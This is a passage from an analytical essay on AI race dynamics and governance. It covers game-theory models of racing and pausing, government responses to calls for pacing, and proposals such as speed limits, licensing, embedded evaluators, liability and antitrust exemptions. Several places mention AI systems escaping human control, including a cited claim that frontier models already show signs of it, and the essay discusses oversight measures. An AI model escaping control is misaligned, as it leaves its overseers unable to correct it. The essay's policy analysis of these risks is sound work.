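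A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* were 0.7, the two limits would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty would lower them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a country that raced could no longer count on winning.

A clear lead also changes the result. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. That country will pause if *C* is above 1.4, even if its rival races. The rival will pause too, but only if *C* is above 3.6, because below that it sees a chance to overtake a leader that pauses. Between those values, only the rival races, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

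The model's main weakness is that losing to a rival is never worth less than 0, while a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A government might think living at the mercy of an enemy would be just as bad. If losing were also worth −*C*, each country would do better to race whatever its rival did, however large *C* was. The 15% is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control.

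In practice, governments' restraint depends on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But in January 2025 Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results with the government.

### What rivals know about each other

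Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find more dangerous outcomes than Roussel and colleagues do. They add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which enmity can make a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but no worse. Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be many times worse than defeat, which is a large part of why they find more room for a pause.

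The danger in this model depends on how reliably a small advantage wins the race. If luck mostly decides the winner, a country gains little by cutting safety. If the better performer always wins and both countries know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to 100%. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 50%, while a lead of 0.09 gives 10%, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

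Learning a rival's capability can also make a race safer, because countries compete less when they discover that one is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small advantage nearly always decides the race.

Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a country that is ahead may race if it thinks it is behind. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model.

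The race becomes even more dangerous if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, because a country's own caution then protects it less. This is probably true of AI, since the country that comes second might well finish its own superintelligence anyway. Roussel and colleagues leave this possibility out and acknowledge that it could change their results.

### Whether an American lead makes AI safer

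Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a national AI project, argues that the United States needs to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. With a "healthy lead", it could use some of that time for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rival. It could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner fears, too, that a dictatorship with superintelligence could stay in power indefinitely.

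Amodei partly shares this view. He wants democracies to slow down and still stay ahead. In his essay calling for pacing, he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*).

Roussel and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because in its unequal race the clear leader is more willing to pause. But a lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to pause. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would, since the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for keeping superintelligence under control. A government that overestimates its rival, as the US Air Force did, may also think it has no lead.

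A lead can also provoke the other side. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries racing for risky technology. In the model, a weak or only moderately hostile country that is behind will wait until it catches up before using the technology, but between bitter enemies, a larger gap can increase the risk.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing defeats its own purpose. The case for it assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If that is true, they say, the racing country has to survive three dangers:

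1. Its rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and may attack before the project is finished.
2. A system able to defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it.
3. Whoever controls the system could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

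They conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

Those payoffs partly assume the conclusion, because a government that expects to win safely would value racing alone at much more than 2. Another of their examples shows how reasonable people can start a race. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20% chance of building one and either losing control of it or dominating the world. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead unless an agreement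 lowers the 20% to less than 10%.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance with such an agreement, because they expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to businesses and armies, so inspectors would have to look inside the main commercial developers.

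Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Rendall and colleagues reply that cyberattacks might not stop a project and that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war.

Both sides of the argument usually assume that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think this isn't obvious, and suggest that American technology companies have helped to spread the idea. Supporters of racing can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But Alibaba is only one company, and the Chinese government may have other priorities. The government could still decide to race if it came to believe that the United States already was.

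### How governments responded to the calls for pacing

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). TechRadar reports that he refused to slow down because the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, he was setting the winner's advantage at 1 and the harm from losing control near 0, and racing is the only strategy that can last at those values.

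His tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The US government had planned to ask the other G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

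China dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had warned about a Chinese lead.

The Chinese government has nevertheless shown growing concern about AI. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the essay's language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (LessWrong,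 *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for people to stay in control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His call required no sacrifice from Chinese developers, and a government that fears losing control of AI can still distrust an American proposal to slow down.

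On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security without the two leading powers, the United States and China. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Both developers with mission-protecting ownership signed, but so did Microsoft, an ordinary company, and the promises were too mild to reveal much about any of them.

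Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must also be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Guterres can't bind any country, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

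By early December, no government was known to have responded to the calls for pacing by setting a binding limit on how fast its developers could advance or how capable their models could become. The White House Accord was voluntary, and China's safety law was still a plan.

Washington did issue one binding rule in November, but it was aimed at China. Data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need an American licence to supply customers there with advanced American chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips abroad. It may slow Chinese developers and lengthen the American lead, but it doesn't require any American developer to use that lead for safety.

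## Institutions proposed to reduce race pressure

There is no shortage of designs for reducing race pressure. Many of them rest on the view that only rules that bind every developer can make a race safe. The case for that view runs as follows:

1. A developer hurries because it wants the prize and because other people bear most of the danger.
2. Slowing down alone changes neither. The prize goes to a rival, whose models are as dangerous as before.
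3. New owners can change what one developer wants, but not what its rivals want.
4. A rule that binds everyone lets each developer be careful without losing its place.

Anthropic argued much the same in June 2026. In a statement quoted by Dawn, it wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than a joint pause. In Gan's model, even the most extreme restraint by one developer achieved only about a quarter as much as a common rule.

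An arrangement that changes what developers gain, or what they can see of each other's actions, may help even if no law requires it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can hold each other to a slower pace without any law, as long as the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing.

It helps to compare the designs by whether they shrink the prize for being first, make developers bear more of the harm they cause, let rivals verify that a developer is holding back, and bind developers that would refuse to take part. The last criterion matters because the least careful developer is also the least likely to volunteer.

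### A limit on the pace

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This would somewhat reduce the advantage of finishing first. If Alder finished a model two months before Birch, Alder couldn't use the model to build its successor during those two months.

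The proposed waits would delay AI automation only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These are median forecasts from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

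Amodei also wants capability thresholds, which would block a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that developers use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up. But a cap would have to be very low, since in Gan's model, halving research delays the end of the takeoff period by only four months.

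The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the wait and the postponement, so investors also seem to have thought the company was giving up little.

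### Permission to train and release

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model, or in some versions even train it, until a regulator approves. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system, based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. Before training a very large model, the developer describes it, predicts its abilities and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then authorises training.
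2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its use and for continued monitoring.

Licensing reduces the expected payoff from carelessness. Suppose a regulator caught one in three hurried models, and the developer then got nothing. If Birch were careful, Alder would get 48 on average from hurrying instead of 72, which is less than the 50 it would get from being careful.

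The regulator would need reliable tests, and nobody yet has them for loss of control. *Certified Safe* also lists secret internal use among the main obstacles, since a developer could use an unapproved model for its own research. To address this, Amodei proposes letting the government block internal training and use as well as releases. Lifland expects endless disputes over such decisions but still prefers this arrangement to trusting the companies.

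Aviation shows that licensing can improve safety, but also that competition can weaken oversight. American airlines recorded only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing, which was hurrying to match a new Airbus. Two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Altman and Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that they supported some form of approval system. OpenAI's 2026 plan gave the government no power to block a model. The FRONTIER Act, which would license evaluators, was still before Congress in late 2026.

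### Evaluators inside the companies

A speed limit does little if nobody can tell whether a developer is obeying it. Birch can't see from outside whether Alder is using a new model in its research. An embedded evaluator could check Alder's internal records and confirm that Alder is waiting, without revealing anything else about the model.

Amodei proposed that groups such as METR verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Outside evaluators have already found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

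Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, whose risks are hard to judge from published accounts. Supervisors don't always act on what they find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its own supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

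Unlike bank supervisors, private evaluators can't give orders, and a company that invited one in could ask it to leave, so Amodei wants the law to require access. Even then, evaluators wouldn't reduce the prize for winning the race or make anyone pay for harm. They would mainly help by making promises to slow down believable.

### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for accidents is the most direct remedy for the hazard externality. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and he doesn't want compliance with AI rules to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability isn't enough on its own.

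Liability may not make a developer careful, partly because a company can't pay more than it owns. Alder would be careful only if it expected to pay more than 110 for an accident, but the accident also destroys the prize, and Alder may own nothing else worth that much. The "reasonable care" standard is also weak, because courts judge it partly by what is customary in an industry. If every developer hurries, courts may come to consider hurrying reasonable.

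Compulsory insurance would make Alder pay for the risk of an accident before one happened. If an accident did 150 of damage, an insurer that saw Alder hurrying would charge at least 30, so hurrying would bring Alder at most 42 instead of 72. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that AI developers be required to carry such insurance, and that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk too large to insure.

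American nuclear reactor owners share the cost of large accidents. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its own insurance covers, the owners of the others must contribute, up to a legal limit. A similar pool for AI would give Anthropic a financial reason to worry about xAI's safety. But insurers set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened. A large enough disaster could also bankrupt the insurer and leave claims unpaid.

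### Sharing the prize

Developers would have less reason to race if the winner kept less of the profit. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. OpenAI's old profit cap was similar, since returns above the cap would have gone to its charity.

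Who receives the winner's money makes a large difference to whether developers hurry. If the winner had to give half of its prize of 100 to the public, Alder would still hurry, because against a careful Birch it would expect 36 from hurrying and 25 from being careful. If the winner instead had to pay 40 to the loser, Alder would expect about 46 from hurrying and 50 from being careful, and being careful would remain the better choice even if Birch hurried. Any payment to the loser above about 34 would have this effect.

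Sharing the winnings with the public is fairer than sharing them with the loser, but it reduces race pressure only when combined with another measure, such as making developers pay for accidents. If the winner gave away half, the payment needed to deter hurrying would fall from 110 per accident to 55. Sharing with the loser reduces race pressure more, but two competitors that agreed to split their winnings would look very much like a cartel.

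OpenAI's Charter makes a more radical promise. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed, which is close to an enmity of 0 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

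If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would have one fewer rival and more time to be careful. But OpenAI alone decides which projects qualify, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that it hasn't set any criteria it could later change. Investors and employees, who own most of OpenAI, would also lose their chance at the rewards of winning the race and get nothing in return. OpenAI has given no public sign of invoking the promise.

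A joint international laboratory would put the rivals in one organisation. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, in which member countries would develop the most advanced AI together at a secure site and ban such work everywhere else. Members would share the results, so none would gain by developing the technology first, and each could watch the others' scientists at work.

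Without the ban, the joint laboratory would be one more competitor, and in Gan's model even a very careful extra competitor slightly raises the risk. The ban is the difficult part of the proposal because governments would need a way to find and stop secret projects. Barnett and Scher call this ability an "Off Switch" and would start by monitoring specialised chips, but they want to use it for a worldwide halt, not for a joint laboratory. No government has publicly begun to build an Off Switch or a joint laboratory.

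### Holding companies to their missions

Some critics would rather make developers keep their existing promises. The campaign Not For Private Gain wants attorneys general to enforce them. If OpenAI had to notify California's attorney general whenever it overruled its safety staff, his office could go to court before a disputed release. Anthropic could give its trustees the power to stop a release without first having to replace directors.

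Members of the public have few rights under either structure. Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for ignoring its stated benefit, but only if they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. At the price Parekh reports for 30 November, about 20,000 Anthropic shares would meet the $2 million threshold, so a pension fund or a rich campaigner could now sue. They would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who considered the question honestly. Legislators could let any citizen sue, as some American environmental laws do.

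Stronger enforcement of their missions would make OpenAI and Anthropic take into account more of the harm they cause. It wouldn't affect Google, Meta or xAI, which have no comparable mission. It could also discourage companies from adopting one, since xAI escaped its duties by dropping its benefit status.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down if none will do so alone and governments won't make them. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

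An agreement to delay new models resembles one between factories to produce less, because customers have to wait longer for a better product. A good motive may not make it legal. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

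The legal risk depends on how a pause comes about. Felstead examines four versions from a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers pause whenever anyone's model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
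| Each developer signs up with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Considerable, though an independent auditor with objective tests would help |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Developers can probably test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and share safety methods and accident reports. Exchanging release dates or prices is riskier. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

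The antitrust problem led to a lawsuit within a week of Amodei's first essay. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued those three companies and Musk's SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on such public statements and doesn't call the safety concerns fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also cites possible harm to paying subscribers.

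Public endorsements of a slower pace are weak evidence of an agreement, since companies can reach the same opinion independently. The talks between the companies could be more serious, depending on what they discussed.

Several people have proposed antitrust exemptions. An existing law protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict what companies sell. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that are public, temporary and open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrower bill, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, that would let developers exchange information and assistance to reduce serious risks. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress had enacted none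 of these exemptions by the time of the lawsuit.

The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request, calling it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption from regulation (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), on the other side of politics, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

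Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance or answer companies' questions in advance. One recalled that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Guidance is easier to correct than a law, but Felstead warns that it can't stop private lawsuits, and the people who sued in September were private citizens.

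A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. It would also bind developers that did not want to cooperate, whereas an antitrust exemption would only allow willing developers to cooperate.

### Objections

A speed limit on AI development could protect whichever companies are ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for one while his company was winning. A limit on every company's rate of growth would keep the companies in their current order, but one that applied only at the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would let smaller companies catch up. It would still be wise not to let the leading companies choose the limit.

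Development could also move abroad, though this is a serious objection only to a long American delay. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the 60-to-90-day wait would probably use up only part of that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, and so would require a deal with China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a verified slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control.

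Any institution that can stop a model can abuse that power. A licensing agency would have given the US government another way to put pressure on Anthropic in their dispute. Published criteria and appeals to a court would help prevent abuse, but they would also slow the response to a real emergency. The risk is greatest for a joint laboratory, which would have no competitors. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime as medium even under the halt they prefer.

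Delay also causes deaths that faster progress would have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year. A six-month delay would then lead to five million deaths, which equals the expected loss from a 1 in 1,600 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. On those invented numbers, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible, or who doubts that developers would use the time well, could reasonably reject the delay.

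### The designs compared

A speed limit and embedded evaluators complement each other best, because the evaluators can check that developers obey the limit. Neither makes developers pay for harm. Liability and insurance could do that for accidents small enough to insure.

| Design | Shrinks the prize for being first? | Makes developers bear more of the harm? | Lets rivals verify restraint? | Binds those who would refuse? |
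|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on pace | Partly, since a lead grows more slowly | No | Only with inspectors | Yes at home, not abroad |
| Licensing with power to block | Slightly | Partly, through lost sales | Partly, if the regulator publishes results | Yes at home, not abroad |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | Yes | Only if a law requires them |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | No | Yes, up to what developers and insurers can pay | Partly, through insurers' checks | Yes, where courts can reach them |
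| Windfall sharing | Yes if rivals share the money, little if the public gets it | No | No | Only as a tax or legal duty |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a leader | Yes, for OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Joint international laboratory | Yes, among members | Partly, since members share the danger | Yes, among members | Only with a worldwide ban |
| Enforcement of company missions | No | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic | Slightly, through court cases | No, a company can avoid having a mission |
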